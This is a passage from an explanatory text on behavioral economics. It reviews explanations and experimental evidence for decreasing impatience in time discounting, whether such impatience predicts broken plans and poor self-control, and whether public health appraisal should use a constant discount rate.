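All the waits in Thaler's study started on the same day, so the results cannot show whether the discount rate fell because the money came later or because the interval was longer. In 2001 Daniel Read argued that the length of the interval was responsible. Under his explanation, subadditive discounting, people discount more in total when an interval is split into parts than when they consider it as a whole.

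al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2014), in *Foundations and Properties of Time Discount Functions*, define this with a discount function that has two dates. D(r, t) is the weight that an outcome at date t has when a person discounts it back to date r. Discounting is subadditive if

D(r, s) × D(s, t) < D(r, t)

for any date s between r and t. The table compares three people who all give an outcome in 12 months a weight of 0.455. The subadditive person's weight is 1/(1 + 0.1 × the length of the interval in months), whenever the interval starts.

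| Discounting | Months 0 to 6 | Months 6 to 12 | The two halves multiplied | Months 0 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.625 | 0.727 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Subadditive | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.391 | 0.455 |

Hyperbolic and subadditive discounters make the same choices whenever the interval starts now, so a test needs an interval that starts later. Read ran three experiments with divided and undivided intervals. He found strong evidence of subadditive discounting in all three, but no evidence that people discounted later intervals less than earlier ones of the same length.

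Marc Scholten and Read proposed a more general function in 2006, in which both the delay and the length of the interval can matter:

D(r, t) = [1 + α(t^τ − r^τ)^ρ]^(−β/α)

If τ is below 1, people discount an interval less when it starts later. If τ is 1, only the interval's length matters, as for the subadditive person in the table. A ρ of 1 or less makes discounting subadditive. Scholten and Read also found that discount rates rose with length for very short intervals, which is the opposite of subadditivity.

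Whether subadditivity makes people more willing to wait when both options are delayed depends on how they discount. If a person discounts the later outcome back to the date of the earlier one, only the gap between them matters, and the time she is willing to wait does not change. If she discounts each outcome back to today, both intervals start now, and the subadditive person in the table makes the same choices as the hyperbolic one. For this reason, al-Nowaihi and Dhami list subadditivity as a possible cause of the increase in willingness to wait, alongside a true decline in impatience.

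People may give long intervals too little weight because these intervals do not feel proportionally longer than short ones. In *Discounting Time and Time Discounting* (2009), Gal Zauberman and colleagues asked participants how long various delays felt, and found that felt length grew more slowly than actual length. Discount rates fell with delay when the researchers measured delay in calendar time, but were roughly constant when they measured it in felt time. Prompting people to think about duration also made their discounting less hyperbolic, much as in Ebert and Prelec's experiments.

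The mathematics is simple if felt time is logarithmic. Suppose a delay of t months feels like ln(1 + αt)/α months, and a person discounts at a constant rate k per month of felt time. Her discount function is then

exp(−k × ln(1 + αt)/α) = (1 + αt)^(−k/α)

This is generalized hyperbolic discounting. With α = 0.1, for example, 12 months feel like 7.9 and 24 months feel like only 12.2.

Choices between dated outcomes cannot distinguish the time-perception explanation from hyperbolic discounting, because both imply the same discount function in calendar time. The evidence has to come from measuring how long delays feel to people, or from trying to change how long they feel. The explanation matters mainly because it bears on whether decreasing impatience is a preference or an error. Gerber and Rohde suggest that if people's perception of time is irrational, so are the departures from constant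 discounting that it causes.

### Dates that look alike

Ariel Rubinstein doubts that people use a discount function at all. In *"Economics and Psychology"?* (2003), he proposes that they simplify the choice in steps. They first check whether one option is both larger and sooner. If neither is, they check whether the dates or the amounts seem similar. If only the dates do, they take the larger amount, and if only the amounts do, they take the sooner one. If this does not settle the choice, they use some other rule.

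Ignoring dates that seem similar can produce decreasing impatience. A person may see today and a year from now as very different, but ten years and eleven years from now as similar. When both options move into the distant future, she ignores the dates and chooses the larger amount.

Rubinstein looked for choices that would contradict hyperbolic as well as exponential discounting. In his first experiment, 456 students answered one of two questions:

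| Sooner option | Later option | Chose to wait |
|---|---|---|
| $467.00 on June 17, 2004 | $607.07 on June 17, 2005 | 55% |
| $467.00 on June 16, 2005 | $467.39 on June 17, 2005 | 46% |

The second question concerns the last day of the year in the first question. Someone who refuses to wait that day for 39 cents should want more than 39 cents for each earlier day, if her discount rate does not rise with delay and her utility is not convex. For the whole year she should want more than 365 × $0.39, or $142.35. The first question offered only $140.07, so at least as many students should have refused to wait a year as refused to wait a day. Instead, 45% refused to wait the year and 54% refused to wait the day. Rubinstein calculates that random choices would produce such a result about 3% of the time.

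In a second experiment, 54% of students preferred $997 on November 1 to $1,000 on December 1. When four such payments were spread over the year, only 34% preferred to get each one a month earlier for $3 less. Three of the four payments were due before December. If impatience is constant or decreasing, anyone who would give up $3 to get the December payment a month earlier should be at least as willing to do so for those three. Of the 81 students who answered both questions, 19 accepted the reduction only for the single payment and 6 only for the series.

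Rubinstein concludes that similarity explains these choices better, but his procedure has no rule for deciding in advance what counts as similar. It explains the first experiment only if $467.00 and $467.39 look more alike than June 16 and June 17 of a year that is still far off. Increasing impatience would also fit both experiments, since the students seem to have cared more about a delay when it came later. The results contradict hyperbolic discounting for some people but don't establish how those people made their choices.

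### Mistakes in valuing delayed payments

People may also misjudge delayed payments because it is hard to combine an amount and a delay into a single value. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) tests this with a "mirror" of the choice over time, a task that requires similar reasoning but no waiting. Instead of valuing, say, $50 in 12 months, participants valued an immediate payment of $50 "shrunk" 12 times, by 4% each time.

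A mirror has a correct answer, so participants who answer differently lose money, whatever their time preferences. Fifty dollars is worth $48.00 after shrinking once, $30.64 after shrinking 12 times, and $1.62 after shrinking 84 times. These answers imply exponential discounting, with 39% of the value lost every 12 steps.

The researchers recruited 500 people, who did both tasks in random order. They based the main comparison on the task each person did first. The choices over time were hypothetical and covered delays of up to seven years. In the mirrors, each person had a 20% chance of being paid for one of their decisions.

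People undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. In the choices over time, the implied annual loss of value fell by 5.6 percentage points with each additional year of delay. In the mirrors, where nobody had to wait, it fell by 4.8 points with every 12 additional steps, a decline 86% as strong. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic model to the mirrors gave a β of 0.85, even though present bias was impossible.

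People who gave low values in the mirrors also tended to give low values in the matching choices over time, with a correlation of 0.34. Perceived time and distrust cannot easily explain this, because neither affects answers in the mirrors.

Another 645 people made hypothetical choices between earlier and later outcomes and said how certain they were of each answer. They expressed some doubt about 75% of their answers, and when they faced the same list again, they changed their answer 60% of the time. Between delays of about one month and 84 months, the implied annual loss fell by a factor of 4.5 when people had doubts and by a factor of 2 when they had none. Among answers that were both certain and consistent, the decline was a tenth as strong as among the rest. A similar experiment with 500 people and real food delivery vouchers, each valid for one week, gave similar results.

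Enke and colleagues conclude that errors cause at least 90% of the decline. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a correlation, since people who feel certain may also differ from others in their preferences. The researchers also made the task harder for 302 people by writing amounts or dates as arithmetic problems, such as "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12" for $40, with a 25-second limit. People had more doubts, answered less consistently and showed a stronger hyperbolic pattern. This shows that difficulty can cause the pattern, but not how much of the pattern it causes in an ordinary experiment.

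Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. These people may therefore have seen their impatience as partly a mistake.

However, these results mostly concern how the discount rate changes with the length of the wait, and the results for a common delay were different. Moving both payments four or six months into the future lowered the implied annual loss by 4.2 percentage points in the first set of choices over time, by 3.1 in the second and by 4.1 with vouchers, but raised it by 3.8 points in the mirrors. The effect of a common delay was also unrelated to people's doubts, and it did not grow when the task became harder.

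Complexity may explain most of the decline in data like Thaler's, because subadditivity was just as strong in the mirrors and appeared only among people who had doubts. But complexity does not explain the smaller effect of a common delay. The two questions that measure this effect involve a wait of the same length, so people who give too little weight to differences in length will make the same mistake in both, and the mistakes will cancel.

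Critics have questioned whether people understand mirrors. The design comes from *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024), where participants valued lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and mirrors, such as 10% of $25 for sure, and made similar errors in both. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) found that 75% of the participants made mistakes on the comprehension questions. According to the research blog Data Colada, the median valuations of the remaining 25% were correct for the mirrors but not for the lotteries. Oprea replied that his findings still hold for this group's mean valuations, and that the median is a poor summary of their answers.

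The dispute is about lotteries, but the same problem could affect choices over time. Suppose a confused person picks a random row in a list of immediate amounts from $2 to $50. On average she will value a delayed $50 at $26, however long the delay. This implies a loss of 48% per month if the delay is one month, but only 0.8% per month if it is 84 months. Random answers to such a list therefore look strongly hyperbolic. If mirrors confuse people more than ordinary questions do, the 86% figure overstates how much of the usual pattern comes from error.

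When people name dates instead of amounts, careless answers can instead look like increasing impatience, as may have happened in Lipman and Attema's lists.

### Promises that may not be kept

*Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) models choices when the risk of losing a promised reward changes with delay. In this model, the observed discount rate at each moment is the sum of a constant rate of time preference and the risk of losing the reward at that moment, given that it has not already been lost. Impatience decreases if and only if this risk falls with delay.

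The risk can fall because people are unsure whom they are dealing with. Suppose a person does not discount for time itself. She thinks a promisor is equally likely to be fully reliable or unreliable, and that an unreliable person's promise has a 10% risk of failing each month. At first, the average risk is 5% per month. By month 20, most promises from unreliable people will have failed, so a promise that still stands probably comes from a reliable person, and the monthly risk is down to 1.2%. She has decreasing impatience, but she will keep to her plans, because if the promise still stands at month 20, she will judge the risk to be as low as she expected.

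Halevy notes that the risk of death does not fit this explanation, because it rises with age after childhood. He suggests that people may also learn about their own health as they survive, and that this could outweigh the effect of aging.

In 2008 Halevy proposed a different explanation, in which the risk can be constant. It relies on the certainty effect, people's tendency to value an outcome disproportionately more when it is certain than when it is very likely. Only an immediate reward can be certain. If a promised reward has a 1% risk of disappearing each week, then 100 dollars now or 110 in four weeks is a choice between 100 dollars for certain and a 96% chance of 110. If both rewards are 26 weeks further away, neither is certain, and the chances are 77% and 74%.

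Suppose a person gives every uncertain outcome 80% of its usual weight and does not discount for time itself. The 110 dollars in four weeks are worth 110 × 0.8 × 0.96, or about 84.5, so she takes the 100 now. With the extra delay, the 100 is worth 61.6 and the 110 is worth 65.1, so she waits. This is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with a β of 0.8, although it comes from her attitude to risk.

The explanation predicts that an immediate reward will lose its special appeal if it is also uncertain. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma tested this in 1995 with hypothetical choices between 100 guilders and 110 four weeks later. The table shows how many people chose the 100 guilders.

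| Chance of receiving either amount | 100 guilders now | 100 guilders in 26 weeks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 37% | 45 points |
| 90% | 54% | 25% | 29 points |
| 50% | 39% | 33% | 6 points |

A discount function alone cannot explain the change in the first column. Halving the chance of both rewards halves the value of each, so it should not affect which one a person prefers.

Gerber and Rohde reproduce the majority choices in this experiment with a model that treats delay like risk. An outcome with probability p after t weeks has the weight

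exp(−(−ln p + 0.023t)^0.65)

When the outcome is certain, this weight is Ebert and Prelec's discount function with a b of 0.65. A 50% chance has the same effect as 30 weeks of delay, because −ln 0.5 is 0.69, or 0.023 × 30. Waiting four weeks from now therefore reduces the value of a certain outcome by 19%, but reduces the value of a 50% chance by only 6%. The weight also makes impatience decrease between two future dates, which a fixed penalty on all uncertain outcomes does not do.

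Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, tested the explanation with real work. Participants chose how to divide 360 counting tasks between two Wednesdays a week apart, first two days before the earlier Wednesday and again on that day. In one group, each of ten decisions had a 10% chance of determining the workload, as is common in experiments. In another, people knew on the workday that the decision they were making would count. The estimated β was 0.895 in the first group and 0.281 in the second.

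The second figure means work a week later counted for only 28% as much as work today, far below most estimates for effort. But Reddinger argues that earlier estimates were too high because most experiments pay for one randomly selected decision. If he is right, these experiments understate present bias for outcomes that are both immediate and certain.

### Groups of people with constant rates

Pooling different people's answers, as Cairns and van der Pol did when they compared discount functions, can also make a group appear to have decreasing impatience when none of its members does. Suppose half the people in a group discount at a constant 2% per year and the other half at 10%. Their average discount weight after t years is

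½e^(−0.02t) + ½e^(−0.10t)

| | Year 0 | Year 20 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at 2% | 1 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Weight at 10% | 1 | 0.135 | 0.007 |
| Average weight | 1 | 0.403 | 0.187 |
| Patient half's share of the total | 50% | 83% | 98% |
| Group's discount rate | 6.0% | 3.3% | 2.1% |

The group's discount rate at each delay is an average of the two halves' rates, weighted by how much each half still values outcomes at that delay. The impatient half gives almost no weight to the distant future, so the group's rate there is close to the patient half's.

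Prelec proved more generally that if two discount functions have the same degree of decreasing impatience but different levels of discounting, any mixture of them has a higher degree of it than either. A group of hyperbolic discounters will therefore look more hyperbolic than its members. The result also applies to one person whose discount rate varies randomly from one occasion to the next.

Mixtures can produce the standard functions exactly. If discount rates in a population follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10% per month, the average weight is 1/(1 + 0.1t), the hyperbolic function of the running example. Chambers and colleagues prove that any discount function with decreasing impatience whose rate stays above some positive minimum can arise as the equilibrium prices in a market where every participant discounts exponentially.

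The person who is unsure how reliable a promisor is makes the same calculation, because she averages over two constant risks. Economists also use this calculation to argue that public discount rates should fall over time when future rates are uncertain.

Fitting one function to everyone's answers risks distorting the results, but averaging the waits that people accept is safer. With linear utility, the person with a rate of 2% would wait 9.1 years for 120 euros instead of 100, and the person with a rate of 10% would wait 1.8 years. Neither wait changes when both amounts are delayed, so the average stays at about 5.5 years. A mixture of constant rates therefore cannot explain why the mean waits grew in Rotterdam, or why the share of people choosing 100 guilders fell from 82% to 37% in Keren and Roelofsma's experiment.

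An average does not show how many people have decreasing impatience, because a few people whose impatience falls sharply can outweigh many whose impatience is constant or increasing. To find out, researchers need to ask each person several questions and repeat enough of them to tell a real change from an error.

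## Whether decreasing impatience predicts changed plans and poor self-control

Economists care about decreasing impatience largely because it could explain why people abandon diets, put off chores and save less than they intended. But most of the experiments described so far questioned people on a single day, so they measured people's plans without checking whether they kept to them. To check, researchers have asked the same people again when the earlier date arrived, or have compared their answers with how they live.

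### Which choices lead to a broken plan

The woman in the running example will wait up to two months for 120 euros instead of 100 now, and up to four months if the 100 comes in month 10. If the 120 comes one month after the 100, she plans to wait for it and still does when month 10 arrives. If it comes five months after, she plans to take the 100 and does so. She changes her mind only if the gap is between two and four months, in which case she plans to wait but takes the 100 when month 10 arrives.

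Rohde calls this range an interval of vulnerability, an idea she takes from work on time trade-off sequences. In the notation of her DI-index, it runs from t to t + τ − σ when the first choice starts today. Here t is 2, σ is 10 and τ is 12. For someone with an α of 0.2 and the same initial wait of two months, the interval would run from two months to six, so they would also break their plan if the gap were five months. Rohde suggests that such a person may be more likely to smoke, be obese or have credit card debt.

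The width of the interval equals the index times the added delay times the original wait, so it depends on more than the index. Suppose a more patient person has an index of only 0.05 per month but an original wait of ten months. If both outcomes move back by ten months, her interval is five months wide, compared with two months for the woman in the example. How often either of them breaks a plan also depends on how many of the choices she faces fall inside her interval. An accurate index could therefore still predict behavior poorly.

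Increasing impatience leads to reversals in the other direction. A person might be willing to wait up to five months for a larger sum if the wait starts now, but only three months if it starts in month 10. If she can have the smaller sum in month 10 or the larger one four months later, she plans to take the smaller sum, but when month 10 arrives she decides to wait.

All these predictions require three further assumptions. The person's preferences must be time invariant, so that she values an immediate 100 euros the same in month 10 as she does today. She must be able to revise her choice, which she cannot do if she has locked the money in an account. And the two outcomes must keep the same relative value to her.

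Gerber and Rohde show that even a constant discounter may break her plans if the relative value of the two amounts changes. For example, an exponential discounter might be willing to wait up to two months for 120 euros instead of taking 100 because 120 is worth 1.2 times as much to her. If it is worth only 1.1 times as much by month 10, she will then wait only about one month.

People may also change their plans because they learn something new about the outcomes. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, discuss a study of women who opposed anesthesia during childbirth but changed their minds once labor became painful. Researchers have often cited this study as evidence of hyperbolic discounting, but almost all the women who changed their minds were first-time mothers, who may have underestimated the pain.

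### Asking the same people again

Halevy tested these assumptions with first-year students in Vancouver who attended weekly economics tutorials, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort. They chose between 100 dollars now and an amount from 99 to 110 dollars a week later, and also faced the same choice with both payments delayed by four more weeks. Four weeks later, when the earlier of those delayed payments had become immediate, they chose again. The old and new choices were equally likely to count for payment.

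Students could have repeated their first answers to protect themselves against this lottery. In a second experiment, Halevy therefore told them only that there would be another part in five weeks, and paid them according to their later choices.

In *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (2017), Janssens, Kramer and Swart used a similar design with 240 adults from farming households in Nigeria. Participants divided ten vouchers between the next day and a month later, and did the same for dates two months and three months away. Two months later, the researchers unexpectedly let them revise the second division.

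| | Halevy, first experiment (117 students) | Halevy, second experiment (59 students) | Janssens and colleagues (240 adults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant impatience and time consistent | 35% | 37% | 37% |
| Constant impatience but inconsistent | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| Time consistent without constant impatience | 13% | 5% | 19% |
| Neither | 31% | 37% | 24% |

Constant impatience predicted time consistency, but imperfectly. In Halevy's first experiment, 62% of the students with constant impatience were time consistent, compared with 29% of the others. This comparison probably exaggerates the connection, because both measures use the student's first answer about the later pair. An error in that answer makes the student appear to violate both properties.

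Errors in the other answers can create the mixed groups. If only the last answer is wrong, a student with constant impatience will appear inconsistent. But in the first experiment, ignoring one-dollar differences hardly changed the size of this group, and 18 of its 25 members had become less patient. Random error is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The usual explanation for broken plans requires decreasing impatience, time invariance and a later switch towards the immediate reward. Only 3 of the 117 students in the first experiment and 5 of the 59 in the second met all three conditions. In Nigeria, 10% of participants departed from both constant impatience and time consistency in the direction that hyperbolic discounting predicts.

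### Reversals in both directions

Read and colleagues studied the direction of such changes in two experiments by email. In the first, 128 people chose between an amount of money and £1 more a week later, and repeated their choices on successive Tuesdays. On the first Tuesday, 47% took the smaller amount if it was immediate, but only 38% or 39% did if it came later, which is the usual sign of decreasing impatience. But when people chose again as the date of the smaller amount approached, they were about as likely to switch to the larger amount as to the smaller one.

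In the second experiment, 201 Americans chose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 certificate in five. Three weeks later, they got an unexpected chance to choose again, with the $20 certificate now available within an hour. Again, switches in the two directions were almost equally common.

Sayman and Öncüler (2009), in *An Investigation of Time Inconsistency*, found that people may plan to take a smaller reward but then wait for the larger one when the smaller one becomes available. Such reversals were more likely with delays of up to a week. By contrast, Ainslie and Haendel (1983) found that when patients in a substance abuse program changed their choices, they mostly switched from the larger reward to the smaller, earlier one.

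Read and colleagues suggest that people in these two studies influenced each other. The patients may have encouraged one another to take money they could spend over the weekend, while Sayman and Öncüler's business students may have pointed out which option gave the better return. The patients may also have given their first choices less thought because those choices were not binding.

In another experiment in the table, by Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, people chose between fruit and junk food a week in advance and again just before eating. Some studies counted several choices by the same person.

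| Experiment | Reward | Became less patient | Became more patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ainslie and Haendel | Money | 26 | 4 |
| Read and van Leeuwen | Snacks | 70 (to junk food) | 5 (to fruit) |
| Sayman and Öncüler | Money | 29 | 66 |
| Read and colleagues, first experiment | Money | 44 | 42 |
| Read and colleagues, second experiment | Gift certificates | 19 | 20 |
| Halevy, first experiment | Money | 37 | 24 |
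| Halevy, second experiment | Money | 22 | 12 |
| Janssens and colleagues | Money | 76 | 29 |

The share who became less patient did not differ significantly from half in either of Halevy's experiments, but the combined share, 59 out of 95, did. So the results for money do not rule out some tendency towards impatience, but it is much less regular than it would be under hyperbolic discounting.

The snack experiment shows a far stronger tendency. Hunger can't explain all of it, because among people who had recently eaten on both occasions, 23 switched to junk food and only one to fruit. But calling this hyperbolic discounting assumes that junk food gives more pleasure at once and fruit gives greater benefits later, and Read and colleagues point out that the experiment measured neither. They prefer George Loewenstein's explanation that the sight or smell of food creates a desire for it. People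 can usually eat the food they see right away, so it is easy to mistake the effect of its presence for an effect of time.

Work is a better test in this respect because it is clearly unpleasant when people do it, and experiments with work did find present bias. Halevy questions the contrast that *Working Over Time*, by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, draws between work and money, because participants made their first decisions about work in a laboratory and their later ones online. This objection is about the setting, so it does not show that people would have kept to their plans.

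### Cash shortages and new information

Many of the switches towards immediate money may reflect a need for cash. In Halevy's first experiment, 25 students refused even 110 dollars a week later in at least one of the two lists that offered 100 dollars immediately. They included 18 of the 37 students who became less patient. Excluding all 25 does not remove the puzzle, because 15 of the remaining 53 students with constant impatience still changed their choices.

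Janssens and colleagues could examine this more directly because they had interviewed the households every week about their finances. They identified people with little access to informal credit whose household wealth had fallen by more than 80% between the two rounds. Of these, 47% had not shown decreasing impatience in the first round but became less patient in the second, probably because they needed the money sooner than they had expected. The figure was 18% among the other participants.

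Participants in Read and colleagues' second experiment gave similar reasons. One had forgotten that her husband's birthday was coming up, and another had just given notice at her job and felt short of money.

Such surprises need not cancel out across people. Suppose in nine months out of ten, a person has a small use for cash that makes the sooner payment better by 1 unit of utility. In the tenth, a large bill makes the later payment better by 20 units. If she has to choose in advance, she should take the later payment, because its average advantage is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1, or 1.1 units. If she can choose again once she knows what kind of month it is, she will switch to the sooner payment nine times out of ten, even though her preferences are consistent.

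*Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) proves more generally that if people receive new information between two choices, then for a broad class of preferences only a complete reversal refutes time consistency. In a complete reversal, the person always ranks the two options in the opposite order later, whatever she has learned. Such reversals are rare, so even the lopsided results from Nigeria do not prove that anyone's preferences were inconsistent. Researchers can learn more by measuring how much money an option is worth to a person, instead of only which one she prefers.

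### A national sample

Most of these experiments used students or other narrow groups. Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024), in *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark*, began with a nationally representative sample of 413 adults in 2009 and questioned 182 of them again in 2010. Participants chose between sums of money up to a year apart and between lotteries, and the researchers used the lottery choices to estimate utility. They also corrected for who agreed to take part and who came back.

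The average β was 1.002 in 2009, so discounting was almost exactly constant. A year later it was 0.989, and the average discount rate had fallen from 10.9% to 7.5% per year. These changes were enough to reject time consistency. For example, someone with linear utility and these average values would decide in 2009 to take 3,000 kroner in a year instead of 3,300 in two years, because the 3,300 discounted by one year would be worth only about 2,976. In 2010 she would value the 3,300 at about 3,036 and change her plan to wait for it, even though her discount rate in 2009 was almost constant.

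Harrison and colleagues' rejection of time consistency depends on how they assume people evaluate lotteries. Their model allowed for people giving too much or too little weight to probabilities, and they found evidence that people did. When they instead assumed that people maximize expected utility, they could no longer reject time consistency (p = 0.37).

Other studies cast doubt on time invariance, at least over long periods. Harrison and colleagues cite research in Mali in which the same people's choices correlated at about 0.7 from one week to the next. In Bolivia, where the measurements were three months apart, the correlation between people's discounting parameters was at most 0.32. The methods differed, so the longer interval may not be the only reason for the lower correlation. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, also reports systematic changes in the same people's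 discounting.

### Smoking, drinking, exercise and saving

If decreasing impatience causes self-control problems, people with a higher index should have more of them. After measuring the index for money, Rohde asked her students about smoking, drinking, exercise, savings, height and weight. They also said how they would ideally spread ten restaurant vouchers over two years and how they expected to use them. A student who expected to use more in the first year than she thought ideal was predicting a lapse of self-control. Rohde also asked whether students exercised or studied as much as they thought they should.

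None of these answers correlated significantly with the index. In regressions controlling for age and sex, the only significant result was for hours of exercise, and it was due to one unusual student.

Students' discount rates, calculated with linear utility, were related to more of the answers. Students with lower rates had more money in savings accounts, for example, and in one regression they expected to depart less from their ideal use of the vouchers. But they exercised less, which is hard to explain. Rohde tested many combinations, so chance could have produced some of these results.

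Because a measure based on money might be a poor guide to behavior that affects health, Attema and Lipman repeated the survey with their index for back-pain treatments, and 91 students completed it. Again, the index did not predict smoking, drinking or body mass. The only significant relationship with health behavior was the opposite of the one expected, as students with a higher index for their own health exercised more.

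### Why the index predicts so little

Both studies were too small to detect a weak relationship. With the 94 students for whom Rohde could calculate the first index, a correlation must be at least about 0.2 to be statistically significant. Measurement error makes relationships even harder to detect. In the Rotterdam comparison of health and money, two measurements of the area index for money correlated at only 0.25. If the DI-index is equally unreliable, a true correlation of 0.4 with some behavior would appear as 0.4 × √0.25, or 0.2, and a study of this size would miss it about half the time.

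This could also explain why discount rates did better in Rohde's data. The index depends on the difference between two answers, so it contains the errors of both, while a discount rate depends on only one answer. This explanation is weaker for Attema and Lipman's study, where students' two index values for a task correlated significantly.

The samples also contained little of the behavior the researchers wanted to explain. Attema and Lipman's students had a mean age of 19 and a mean body mass index of 21.6 (standard deviation 2.2), so hardly any can have been obese. The choice lists excluded many of the most patient students, which narrowed the range further. Students may have understated how much they smoked or drank, although false answers would also have weakened the relationship with discount rates.

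Other researchers have linked decreasing impatience to behavior or personal characteristics. Rohde cites Meier and Sprenger (2010) on credit card debt, two studies by Stephen Burks and colleagues (2009 and 2012), and Courtemanche and colleagues (2015) on body weight. All four studies estimated quasi-hyperbolic discounting and assumed linear utility.

These studies do not isolate the effect of decreasing impatience, because a lower β may reflect only heavier discounting at all delays. Comparing people with the same δ would largely solve this problem, but differences in utility curvature could still distort the estimates of both parameters.

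The positive findings may still be right. Assuming linear utility does not always produce a link between decreasing impatience and poor self-control, since Tanaka and colleagues (2010) also assumed it and found no association with self-control problems. There is also some evidence from real decisions. Halevy reports that Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) found that people whose hypothetical choices showed present bias were more likely to open savings accounts that restricted withdrawals.

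That finding suggests another reason for the weak correlations. People who foresee temptation may commit themselves in advance and save as planned, while others with the same discount function do not foresee it and fail to save. Decreasing impatience could affect both groups, but a study that compared only their savings might not detect the effect. However, few people accept some offers to help them commit. Halevy cites one study in which 11% of smokers accepted a savings account designed to help them quit.

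The null results on smoking and drinking are therefore too imprecise to refute the theory. The repeated choices about money are stronger evidence against its simplest form, because they directly test whether people change their plans as it predicts.

Merkle, Schreiber and Weber studied a decision with larger stakes, when to retire. In a representative survey of German households, they found that time-inconsistent people retired earlier, and that those still working lowered their planned retirement age as the survey went on. But in this survey they inferred time inconsistency from smoking and overdraft use. Smokers may retire early because their health is worse, and people may use overdrafts because their income is low or irregular, so these results do not separate decreasing impatience from other reasons for changing a plan.

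## Whether public health decisions should use a constant discount rate

A vaccination program may cost money this year and prevent cancers thirty years from now. To judge whether it is worthwhile, a health service needs a discount function. A function taken from experiments on how people choose can describe those choices well and still be a poor rule for public decisions.

Participants in experiments usually decide how long they would wait for a benefit to themselves, whereas a health service weighs benefits to different people, some of whom do not exist yet. Participants' answers may also reflect a shortage of cash, confusion or doubts about payment. If someone takes 100 euros today because she doesn't trust the researcher to pay her later, her choice is no reason for a health service to care less about future patients. Evidence that people discount at a constant rate would not show that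 a government should do the same. Even if everyone discounted at a constant 15% per year, a government could consider that rate too high for weighing the health of the next generation.

### One healthy year in thirty years

Suppose a program costs £10,000 now and gives one person an extra year of full health in 30 years. The table shows how much that year is worth relative to a healthy year now, under two constant rates and the hyperbolic function 1/(1 + 0.035t), with t in years. Over the first year, the hyperbolic function and the 3.5% rate reduce value by the same amount.

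| Discount function | Weight at year 30 | Cost per discounted healthy year | Weight at year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 3.5% | 1/1.035³⁰ = 0.356 | £28,100 | 0.032 |
| Constant, 1.5% | 1/1.015³⁰ = 0.640 | £15,600 | 0.226 |
| Hyperbolic, starting at 3.5% | 1/2.05 = 0.488 | £20,500 | 0.222 |

A health service willing to pay up to £25,000 for a healthy year would reject the program at a constant 3.5% and accept it under either of the other functions. Over 30 years, the hyperbolic function is equivalent to a constant rate of 2.4%, so the choice between 3.5% and 1.5% matters more here than the choice between a constant and a falling rate. Whether the rate falls matters more over a century, when the hyperbolic weight is about seven times the weight at a constant 3.5%.

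### Keeping to a plan

The main argument for a constant rate is that it lets a health service keep to its plans. Suppose the service must choose between a program that adds 100 healthy years in year 30 and one that adds 120 in year 36. Under the hyperbolic function, these are worth 48.8 and 53.1 healthy years today, so it plans the second program. If it applies the same function afresh in year 30, the first program is worth 100 and the second only 99.2. It then switches to the first and wastes whatever it has spent preparing for the second. If it foresees the switch, it might commit to a program that is smaller and later than the one it wanted. At a constant 3.5%, it prefers the first program from the start and still prefers it in year 30.

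However, a government can be consistent without a constant rate if its weights depend on the calendar date, as in Strotz's birthday example. It could apply a lower rate to all years from 2056 onwards, whenever it makes the decision, and its plans would stay consistent. The argument rules out only a falling schedule that restarts with every new decision.

The UK Treasury has used a discount rate that declines with delay. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a supplement to the Green Book, the government's manual for appraising public spending, sets a standard rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years of a project and 3% for years 31 to 75. At these rates, a project that pays £100 million in year 30 is worth £35.6 million today, and one that pays £120 million in year 36 is worth slightly more, at £35.8 million. But if the government appraises both projects again in year 30 using the same schedule,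 the 3.5% rate applies to the remaining six years, and the first project is worth more, at £100 million compared with £97.6 million for the second.

A constant rate does not guarantee consistency, because governments can revise it. Cutting the rate from 3.5% to 3% raises the present value of £120 million in six years from £97.6 million to £100.5 million. A government choosing between that sum and £100 million now would therefore take the £100 million at the old rate but wait at the new one. This change is reasonable if the government has learned something new about the economy.

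### Following citizens' preferences

Citizens pay for public programs and receive the benefits, which is a reason to use their discounting. If they give a healthy year 30 years from now a weight of 0.49 and their health service uses 0.36, the service will reject some prevention programs they would want. Attema and colleagues cite a similar view from Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi, who argued for using data to decide whether different kinds of outcome need different discount rates.

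But someone with decreasing impatience may not have one stable preference for the health service to follow. Today she may prefer the program with 120 healthy years, but in year 30 she may prefer the one with 100, so satisfying either preference means overriding the other. Estimated discount rates also differ between surveys. For people's own health, the median rate was 6.1% in the TEMPUS survey but 2.2% in Paris.

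Surveys also cannot include future generations. In a submission to a 2026 review of the Treasury's rates, the research center CETEx recommended a pure time preference of zero, meaning no discounting for delay alone. It argued that any higher value favors present generations' consumption over that of future generations, and that this is hard to justify morally.

HM Treasury partly accepts this argument in its February 2026 guidance. For projects that last more than 50 years, analysts must repeat the calculation without pure time preference. This raises the present value of £1 million in year 100 from about £51,000 to £77,000. The Treasury treats the difference as an estimate of how much wealth pure time preference transfers from the future to the present.

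Individual preferences are a better guide when the person who waits is also the one who benefits. For example, a patient may choose between a quick treatment and a better one with a waiting list. Her doctor can respect that choice even if the government does not use her discount function to allocate the national budget.

### Why official long-run rates fall

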